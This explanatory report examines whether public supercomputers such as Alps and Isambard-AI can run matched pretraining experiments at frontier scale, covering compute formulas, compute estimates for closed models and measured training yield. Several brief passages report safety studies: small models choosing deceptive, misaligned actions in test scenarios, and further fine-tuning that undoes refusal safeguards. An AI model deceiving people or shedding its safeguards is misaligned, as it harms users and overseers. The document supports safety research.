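# Whether national research supercomputers can host frontier-scale pretraining experiments

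## Pretraining, interventions and control arms

A national research supercomputer is a large, government-funded computer shared by scientists from many fields, who apply for time on it. The newest ones contain thousands of chips of the class that companies use to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. This makes it conceivable to run a certain kind of AI safety experiment outside those companies. Some questions about why a model behaves as it does can be tested cleanly only by building the model twice, once with a deliberate change to the first stage of its training and once without, and comparing the two. Researchers have done this with small models. Whether a public machine could host such a comparison at the scale of the leading commercial models depends first on how much arithmetic the training takes, which a short formula can estimate fairly well.

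### How a model gets its parameters

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks that software splits text into before a model processes it. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how performance improves with size, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model computes its probabilities using a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values for these numbers.

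In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it. The computer checks each prediction against the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable, then moves to the next passage. Because the text itself supplies the answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use nearly all the text they can collect. For example, the larger version of Apertus, an openly documented family of models from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, according to *Apertus* (2025). Leading commercial models need more computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (chips that do many calculations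 at once) or similar processors.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining requests. Developers instill these habits in post-training. They train the base model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

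Pretraining is still worth studying for safety, even though post-training has grown in importance over the past two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, but capability is only part of what safety researchers want to explain. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI in small models' pretraining data, gave all the models identical post-training, and found that the differences in behaviour shrank but did not vanish. They also point out that pretraining typically takes up most of the computation and exposes the model to most of its data. This is true of the openly documented models they cite, but few outsiders can check whether it is true of closed commercial models.

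### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in large training runs, as about 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit number format. At that speed, one H100 would need 10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Real training would take longer because it runs well below peak speed.

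A rule of thumb gives the size of a run before anyone has started it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Active" matters only for some models, discussed below. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, summed over the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number from the layer below and adding the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass computes how much the error would change if each parameter changed. It also computes this for the intermediate numbers in each layer, which it needs to carry the correction down to the layer below. Each of these two computations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

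*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives this derivation in an appendix. The *Scaling Laws* study had arrived at the same factor of 6 a few months earlier, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models scale, still uses it. The factor depends on a counting convention. Modern chips perform a multiplication and the addition after it as one fused step, which could fairly be counted as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that tracks AI models, counts it as two because chip makers normally do so when they advertise speeds. Counting one way for the model and the other way for the machine gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

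The rule leaves out the computation needed for attention, the mechanism that lets a language model's prediction at one position draw on earlier positions in the text. This computation grows with the length of text that the model handles at once. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* includes a term for it in every layer, 2 × S × d, where S is the length in tokens and d is the width of the layer. In a hypothetical model with layers 10,000 numbers wide and inner blocks four times wider, the parameters would contribute 1.6 × 10^9 per layer to that formula. The attention term would add 1.6 × 10^8 at a length of 8,000 tokens, a tenth as much as the parameters, and 2 × 10^9 at 100,000 tokens, more than the parameters.

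The error has been small because developers have done most pretraining on fairly short stretches of text. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which spent only about 5% of its training on very long texts. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%, which hardly matters for judging whether a supercomputer is large enough. Erben and colleagues recommend finer formulas if training ever shifts mainly to lengths above 100,000 tokens.

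Now a worked example, for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Let it have 110 billion parameters and let its developers pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens. The steps, as a calculation:

- FLOP per token: 6 × 110 × 10^9 = 6.6 × 10^11
- FLOP for the whole run: 6.6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 = 9.9 × 10^24, or about 10^25

The same calculation gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly six tenths of 10^25, for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the team trained it from scratch on Alps, the supercomputer at Switzerland's national computing centre, CSCS. A public machine has therefore already completed a pretraining run of this size.

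"Frontier scale" here means a training run of 10^25 FLOP or more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its provider. The threshold is a low bar for "frontier" because Epoch AI has listed 33 models at or above it, the largest at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The newest entries on that list date from around mid-2025.

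### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small gating component sends each token to only a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters and activates about 13 billion for each token. Only the activated parameters belong in the formula.

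Using a model's total parameter count instead of the parameters active per token can overstate its training compute enough to invalidate a plan. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute works out to 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the run at frontier scale, when it falls short by a factor of more than seven.

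DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is harder to classify. Its technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and more than 32 trillion training tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the token count at 33 trillion. Using that count and the active parameters, the calculation yields 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 line. Using all the parameters would yield 3.2 × 10^26, about 33 times too high. Attention over long texts could bring the true total above 10^25, so the model's classification depends on which operations are counted. This is encouraging for experimenters, since a model with a trillion or more parameters need not require a run of 10^26 FLOP, though the machine must still hold all the experts in memory, including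 the idle ones.

### Why one run is not enough

An intervention run is a pretraining run in which researchers deliberately change one thing. The simplest case is removing a class of documents. For example, a team worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can remove documents on the relevant biology from the training text, pretrain a model from scratch on the rest, and test what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but they note that a modest amount of further training tends to undo that kind of safeguard. It is harder to restore knowledge that was filtered out before pretraining.

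Suppose the filtered model answers 30% of the biology questions correctly. Removing the documents might explain that score, but so might the model's small size or short pretraining, and the model might have scored the same with the documents left in. To find out, the team needs the score of an otherwise identical model that was pretrained on the documents. The run that produces this second model is the control arm, and the two runs together are a matched pair.

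*Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an ICH guideline on drug trials for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, explains that a control group shows what would have happened to the patients without the treatment. The test and control groups should be alike in everything that could influence the outcome except the treatment. A trial could do without a fresh control group if the course of the disease were perfectly predictable, but the guideline notes that it usually is not. The behaviour of a new language model is not that predictable either, so pretraining experiments need a control too. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the pretraining data, the resulting model chose the misaligned action (deceiving people, for instance) in 31% of one set of test scenarios. The unfiltered model did so in 45%, and without that comparison the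 31% would look alarming.

If a team deletes a tenth of the data and changes nothing else, the filtered model also trains for less time, so the comparison mixes the effects of filtering and shorter training. O'Brien and colleagues repeated part of the remaining text for their filtered models so that every arm trained on 550 billion tokens. This introduces a small difference, since the filtered models see more repetition.

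The control arm does not always have to be a new run. ICH is wary of external control groups in clinical trials because patients from another time and place may differ in ways nobody recorded. An existing model is easier to use as a control if its developers have published everything. Tice and colleagues started their baseline from the unfiltered model that O'Brien's team had already pretrained. At larger sizes, the Apertus models are natural candidates because their developers have released the weights, data, code and training recipe. A team that could repeat that recipe with a single change would already have its control arm. Most commercial frontier models cannot serve as controls because their developers do not disclose the data or the recipe.

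However carefully a pair of pretraining runs is matched, it has only one model in each arm, whereas a drug trial has many patients in each. Two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values produce slightly different models, so a single pair cannot separate a small effect from chance. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* come from rewording and reordering the test questions in eight ways, so they measure sensitivity to phrasing, not run-to-run variation. A drop from 45% to 31% may well be too large to be chance, but a subtler effect would call for several pairs and proportionally more compute.

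The experiments so far are also small. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/440 of 10^25. Only larger runs can show whether effects at that size persist or weaken in frontier models, and whether new ones appear.

### The machines, and the question

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a national pool of computers for public researchers, universities and smaller companies, with uses ranging from healthcare to clean energy. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a general-purpose processor. Applicants go through a portal, and successful ones receive an allocation of a fixed number of GPU-hours to use by a deadline. Alps and the German machine JUPITER use the same chip. The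 United States also has a shared pool, the National AI Research Resource, in addition to its Energy Department's supercomputers.

Whether a research group could run a matched pair on one of these machines, with each arm at 10^25 or even 10^26 FLOP, depends on the machine's speed, the time available and the allocation rules. Speed here means the useful training each GPU-hour delivers after all losses, and it determines how long a run takes. A run that would take a month on the whole machine takes far longer on the share one project can expect. The control arm can double the machine time used, leaving less for other scientists who are waiting. The group also needs permission to use the machine, so the rules on who gets an allocation, and how large it may be, matter as much as the hardware.

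## How much compute frontier training runs use

Most developers of closed models publish neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate training compute with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Figures for these models usually come from Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from whatever is public. Its 2025 list grades each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. A later table, which includes models from mid-2026, revises some of the estimates.

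| Model | Released | 2025 list (FLOP) | 2026 table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25, low-precision | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25, high-precision | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, low-precision | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, high-precision | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | no entry | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative |
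| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | no entry | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative |

The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose almost sixfold, from below 10^26 FLOP to well above it. The estimate for Grok-3 fell by about a quarter, even though Epoch had rated the first figure high-precision. Anyone using these numbers to size an experiment can expect them to change again.

### How outsiders arrive at a figure

Epoch prefers to estimate training compute with a formula based on parameter count and dataset size. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, so the remaining uncertainty for that model is the few per cent of compute that the formula leaves out.

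If a developer keeps those numbers private, the next option is to count chips and days. The total is the number of GPUs, times the seconds they ran, times the speed at which they actually worked. GPT-4 makes a good example because the hardware leaked. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and about a third as fast, which makes its peak roughly 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. As a calculation, taking 95 days:

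- GPU-seconds: 25,000 × 95 × 86,400 = 2.05 × 10^11
- FLOP at peak speed: 2.05 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^14 = 6.8 × 10^25

Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about 31% of that peak total, so the two agree if the GPUs averaged 31% of their peak speed. The leak gives the machine time, but the estimate also depends on the efficiency assumed. Assuming 20% would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assuming 50% would give 3.4 × 10^25.

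Sometimes training cost is the only basis for estimating a model's compute. Epoch estimated the compute for Mistral Large by dividing the model's known training cost by a cloud provider's GPU price. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little more than comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

For many closed models, Epoch has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The estimate is the median over all available benchmarks. Because training methods improve, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1,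 which use extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest.

Epoch tested its imputation method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24, and its estimate for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low. With an error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, a model with an imputed 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 0.9 to 4.4 × 10^25. The estimates are usually accurate enough to distinguish 10^25 from 10^26 FLOP.

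Epoch's first estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute appears to have come from benchmark scores. Many people thought the model performed poorly for its size, and inferring compute from performance underestimates the compute of such models. That would explain why the estimate later rose so much.

### Pretraining is not the whole total

The sizes in the table combine pretraining and post-training for the final training run. Only the pretraining part is directly relevant to an experiment that changes the pretraining data, and that part has become harder to estimate from the total.

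Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in the value of post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's simplified example, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the newer methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data.

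OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors to release something sooner.

Post-training could not remain a small share of total compute for long. Epoch cites one estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would greatly increase the total, which is why Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

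A FLOP of reinforcement learning also takes more GPU time than a FLOP of pretraining, because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chip less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that GPUs reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The difference between those two ranges shows how uncertain the figure is, but both are lower than the pretraining range. A project that post-trains both arms of a matched pair, to see which differences survive, will therefore need more GPU time for that stage than its FLOP count suggests.

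The final training run is also a small part of a company's research spending on compute. Denain and Wu compared estimated training costs with that total, using stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up about 10% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. An academic group that repeats a published recipe with one change can skip much of that exploration, so the final-run figure is a better guide to its needs than a company's research budget.

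### The gap in the 2026 figures

Epoch's 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All are closed models from 2026, and their developers have not provided enough information for Epoch to estimate their training compute. A summary page still on Epoch AI's site in September 2026 lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 was more than a year old by then, so larger undisclosed runs may exist.

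The largest unknown runs are probably bigger. In Transformer's late-2025 article, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users. He said that tying up such a large share for months "would be pretty irresponsible", and he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

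OpenAI has since published a different kind of evidence about its pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports internal measurements of perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the resulting graph as showing little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Scores began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3.

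This fits Epoch's account, in which OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from post-training, GPT-4.5 was an unusually large pretraining run, and pretraining began to advance again in 2026. The graph is limited evidence about FLOP, because better data and better algorithms also lower perplexity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute investment, without separating their contributions. OpenAI admits that the graph's set of unseen text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

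### Strong models below 10^25

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose more, and their compute totals are surprisingly low. The formula gives less than 10^25 FLOP for both Arcee's Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Epoch's table agrees with the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Dividing a model's training compute by six times its active parameters gives the approximate number of tokens it was trained on. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 22 billion active parameters, so it was trained on about 4.8 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 22 × 10^9) = 36 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 22 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and 17 billion active parameters. Both models were trained on more tokens than the larger Apertus model but used less compute, because so few of their parameters are active.

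The same table lists the compute estimates beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure of model strength that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 |
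| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight months after GPT-5, ties with it on the index using about a seventh of its estimated compute. Qwen3-235B came within about two points of Grok 4 in the same month on roughly a hundredth of the compute, though the Grok figure is speculative. Models well below 10^25 FLOP now match the best closed models from the summer of 2025, but not the closed models of their own time. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores higher, at 158.6.

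The low totals may understate the compute behind these models, because a developer can train on text generated by a larger model and the formula doesn't count the compute that went into the larger one. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. No comparable figure is available for the models in the table, so it is hard to say how much of their capability comes from larger models.

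The low totals mostly help safety researchers, because a pretraining run of 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP may be enough to study a model that can reason and write code as well as the best systems of 2025. But testing whether an effect persists as pretraining gets larger still requires a large run, however efficient the training is.

### What growth does to a fixed machine

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch's summary page, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. A public supercomputer has roughly the same number of chips throughout its life. If a new one could complete a run of the largest current size in three months, then at that rate the largest run would take it 15 months a year later and 75 months a year after that.

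Companies increase their compute mainly by adding chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 GPUs at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly 320 times the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI, although OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers.

A public machine can supply more compute to a training run only by running for longer. Companies have also lengthened their runs, and Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive during the run. For the machine in the example, extending a run from three months to nine would match only about eight months of fivefold annual growth in training compute.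 Scientists could tolerate a longer run than a company could, since a controlled comparison does not have to beat a competitor's product, but they would wait years for a result about a kind of model that the industry had already replaced.

The fivefold growth rate exaggerates the problem because a fixed machine falls behind on the size of the runs it can host much faster than on the capability of the models it can train. The rate tracks the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. According to Epoch's article on GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant about 56 times. Algorithms also improve, by Epoch's estimate about threefold a year, so the same number of FLOP trains a better model each year.

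### Three sizes to plan with

The later calculations use three run sizes. For scale, each is listed with the number of active parameters a model could have if trained with that much compute on 33 trillion tokens, the number used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The parameter counts come from the same formula.

- 10^25 FLOP, or about 50 billion active parameters. This is half of GPT-4's estimated compute and about the size of the largest open-weight run in the table above. The EU's legal threshold sits here too.
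- 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 billion active parameters. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch put above this line, in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment.
- 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 2.5 trillion active parameters. This is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and it is best treated as a minimum for the largest runs of 2026.

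## How much training a shared supercomputer delivers

Research groups apply for time on a public supercomputer in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. To work out how many GPU-hours a run of 10^25 FLOP needs, a group must know the training yield, which is the useful training FLOP it will get from each GPU-hour after all losses. These losses include the hours when thousands of reserved GPUs sit idle while a crashed job restarts. Advertised speeds can overstate the yield about twentyfold. The best evidence comes from Alps, where the Swiss Apertus team pretrained its 70-billion-parameter model and published enough detail to calculate what the machine delivered.

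### What the advertised speed counts

Isambard-AI's usual headline speed is 21 "AI exaflops", or 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, for 5,448 GPUs. This is its speed with 8-bit numbers, whereas language-model training commonly uses 16 bits and physics simulations mostly use 64. Chips multiply shorter numbers faster, but those numbers are less precise. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the machine's design, gives 8-bit speeds of about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU and about 15 × 10^15 per four-GPU node. Over the whole machine, those speeds total 20 to 22 exaFLOP/s, which matches the headline.

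Halving the length of the numbers should roughly double the speed. *Apertus 1.5* gives the GH200's nominal 16-bit peak as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the chip's 8-bit peak should be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, half the speed in the design paper. The other factor of two almost certainly comes from sparsity, a hardware feature that skips multiplications by zero when zeros fill half of a matrix in a regular pattern. Chip makers often quote speeds with sparsity on, but it doesn't speed up ordinary pretraining, where nearly all matrix entries are non-zero.

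The speed that matters for ordinary training is therefore the dense 16-bit peak. As a calculation, for Isambard-AI:

- 5,448 GPUs × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5.4 exaFLOP/s
- 5.4 ÷ 21 = about a quarter of the headline

Comparing supercomputers by their headline speeds can be badly misleading, because different centres advertise different number formats. Alps reaches 0.43 exaFLOP/s on the 64-bit benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) calculate a 16-bit peak of 10.6 exaFLOP/s for Alps and give 23.3 exaFLOP/s for JUPITER. Counted the way Isambard-AI's headline figure is, Alps would come to about 43 exaFLOP/s, 100 times its TOP500 result. A reader comparing headline figures could easily conclude that Isambard-AI is far faster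 than Alps, though it has half as many GPUs.

### What Alps delivered

The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on a share of Alps reserved for the purpose. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from the computing centre's perspective. Preparations began in 2024, and pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, with the 70-billion-parameter model finishing before the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs at a time, at most 38% of the 10,752 GH200s on Alps.

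With 4,096 GPUs, the run processed 723 tokens per second on each one. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, converts this to FLOP. As a calculation:

- FLOP per token: 6 × 70 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^11
- speed per GPU: 723 × 4.2 × 10^11 = 3.04 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- share of the dense 16-bit peak: 3.04 ÷ 9.89 = 31%
- FLOP per GPU-hour: 3.04 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.09 × 10^18

This is the speed of a job that is running well, so it leaves out the time lost to interruptions. *Apertus* reports around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, but that figure excludes model loading, the slow early phase, failures and downtime. Dividing the run's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 6 million gives 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, which therefore overstates the yield. It is only 4% below the speed of a job that never stops, and a run of several months on thousands of GPUs would very likely lose more than that.

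The same report contains a better basis for the yield. Once the production setup works, the team estimates, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, overheads included. Schlag, in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, likewise gives 4,096 GPUs for three months. As a calculation:

- GPU-hours: 4,096 × 90 × 24 = 8.85 million
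- training yield: 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 8.85 × 10^6 = 0.71 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

The run would have taken 59 days at an uninterrupted 723 tokens per second per GPU, so about a third of the 90 days went to something other than training.

The team counted 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the run, about 7% more than the rule of thumb gives, which would raise the yield to 0.76 × 10^18. The lower yield is the right one to use with run sizes estimated by the rule of thumb, since the yield and the run sizes then omit the same operations. The 90 days is more uncertain, as it is a round estimate of how long a repeat would take with the debugging already done.

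The table goes from one GPU's advertised speed down to its yield. The row for 32 GPUs comes from the team's scaling tests, in which each GPU ran about 80% as fast in the full 4,096-GPU job as in the smallest job.

| What is counted | FLOP/s per GPU | FLOP per GPU-hour | Share of dense 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised 8-bit speed, apparently with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 14 × 10^18 | about 400% |
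| Dense 16-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 100% |
| Apertus 70B on 32 GPUs, while running | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 38% |
| Apertus 70B on 4,096 GPUs, while running | 3.0 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 31% |
| Apertus 70B on 4,096 GPUs, all losses included | 2.0 × 10^14 | 0.7 × 10^18 | 20% |

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 0.7 million GPU-hours at the advertised speed, but 14 million at the yield Alps delivered.

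### Why a small job reaches only 38% of the peak

The largest single drop in the table, from the peak to 38% of it, depends little on the size of the job. A GPU reaches its peak only if it multiplies and adds without pause, with every number already in place. Real training also moves data in and out of memory and performs many operations that aren't included in a FLOP count. Raffi and colleagues encountered this gap with a benchmark they built to estimate computing time from a chip's published specifications. On one node of LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with AMD chips, real training in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, took about 2.5 times as long as estimated.

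Electrical power also limits performance. CSCS caps each GH200 module at 660 watts, which keeps the chip from reaching its nominal peak, so percentages of that peak make Alps look less efficient than it is. By default, a good part of the module's power goes to memory. Language-model training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so the engineers let users switch on an Nvidia setting that slows the memory and speeds up the processor cores within the same power limit. Coles and colleagues report that this measurably increases tokens per second.

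Some of the loss came from the Apertus researchers' choice of an unusual activation function, the non-linear step between a network's layers. In some versions of the software, the function's reference code stopped the whole model from compiling. CSCS engineers wrote a replacement that fixed this and ran about 20% faster. A standard recipe would have avoided the problem, but experiments that need an unusual one could have similar trouble.

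### Spreading one model over thousands of GPUs

No single GPU can hold a model of this size, so the Apertus team divided the work. The four GPUs of a node shared the arithmetic inside each layer. Each group of nodes held a different stretch of layers and passed intermediate results to the next group. Many copies of this arrangement processed different text in parallel. After each step, the copies had to combine their corrections to the parameters so that they all started the next step from the same model.

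Two GPUs in the same node can exchange 1,200 gigabits per second, but each GPU has only a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to the network outside the node. The GPUs computing a layer must constantly exchange data, so the team kept each layer's arithmetic within one node.

Engineers measure how much communication slows training in two ways. In a strong-scaling test, the amount of text processed per step stays fixed as the number of GPUs grows, so each GPU has less to do between exchanges. In a weak-scaling test, the text per step grows with the number of GPUs, so each GPU's work stays the same. The 80% figure for Apertus comes from a strong-scaling test, the harsher of the two, with a fixed 16.8 million tokens per step.

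The engineers had to make several fixes to reach 80%. The training software was sending many small messages, each with its own fixed delay, so they bundled these into fewer, larger ones. They also enlarged the blocks of layers in the assembly line from two layers to five, which raised throughput but also increased traffic.

A harder problem was in the network software. Alps's network sorts traffic into classes so that urgent messages can overtake bulk data, but one type of short control message was sent in the default class. When the network was busy, these messages were delayed behind other traffic, and the GPUs that needed them waited. CSCS found the cause with its industry partners and changed the software to use the proper class. Anyone running the corrected version now avoids the problem.

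### The failures and their repairs

Most of the other problems came from parts of the machine that ordinary scientific jobs stress less. In the early runs on 2,048 GPUs, throughput fluctuated and the job often restarted.

Storage caused much of the variation. The tokenized training text took up about 63 terabytes on a file system shared with other Alps users, whose activity could slow the reading of training data. The engineers moved the data to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and wrote the model's large, sequential saves to conventional disks. They also spread the 20-gigabyte software image, which every node loads when a job starts, across several storage servers because thousands of processes had been fetching it from the same place.

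Problems that the engineers thought they had solved by moving the training text came back when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model. It reads text much faster than the 70-billion-parameter model because each token takes less arithmetic.

Other failures came from the GH200's design, which joins processor and GPU memory into one space. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory. On this chip, some copies ended up in the GPU's memory, and a defect stopped the operating system from clearing them when training needed the room. Jobs then ran out of memory, on different nodes each time. As a stopgap, CSCS flushed the copies before every job and rejected any node that could not free 90% of its GPU memory. Copies could still build up during a long job, and only a later Nvidia driver fixed the problem.

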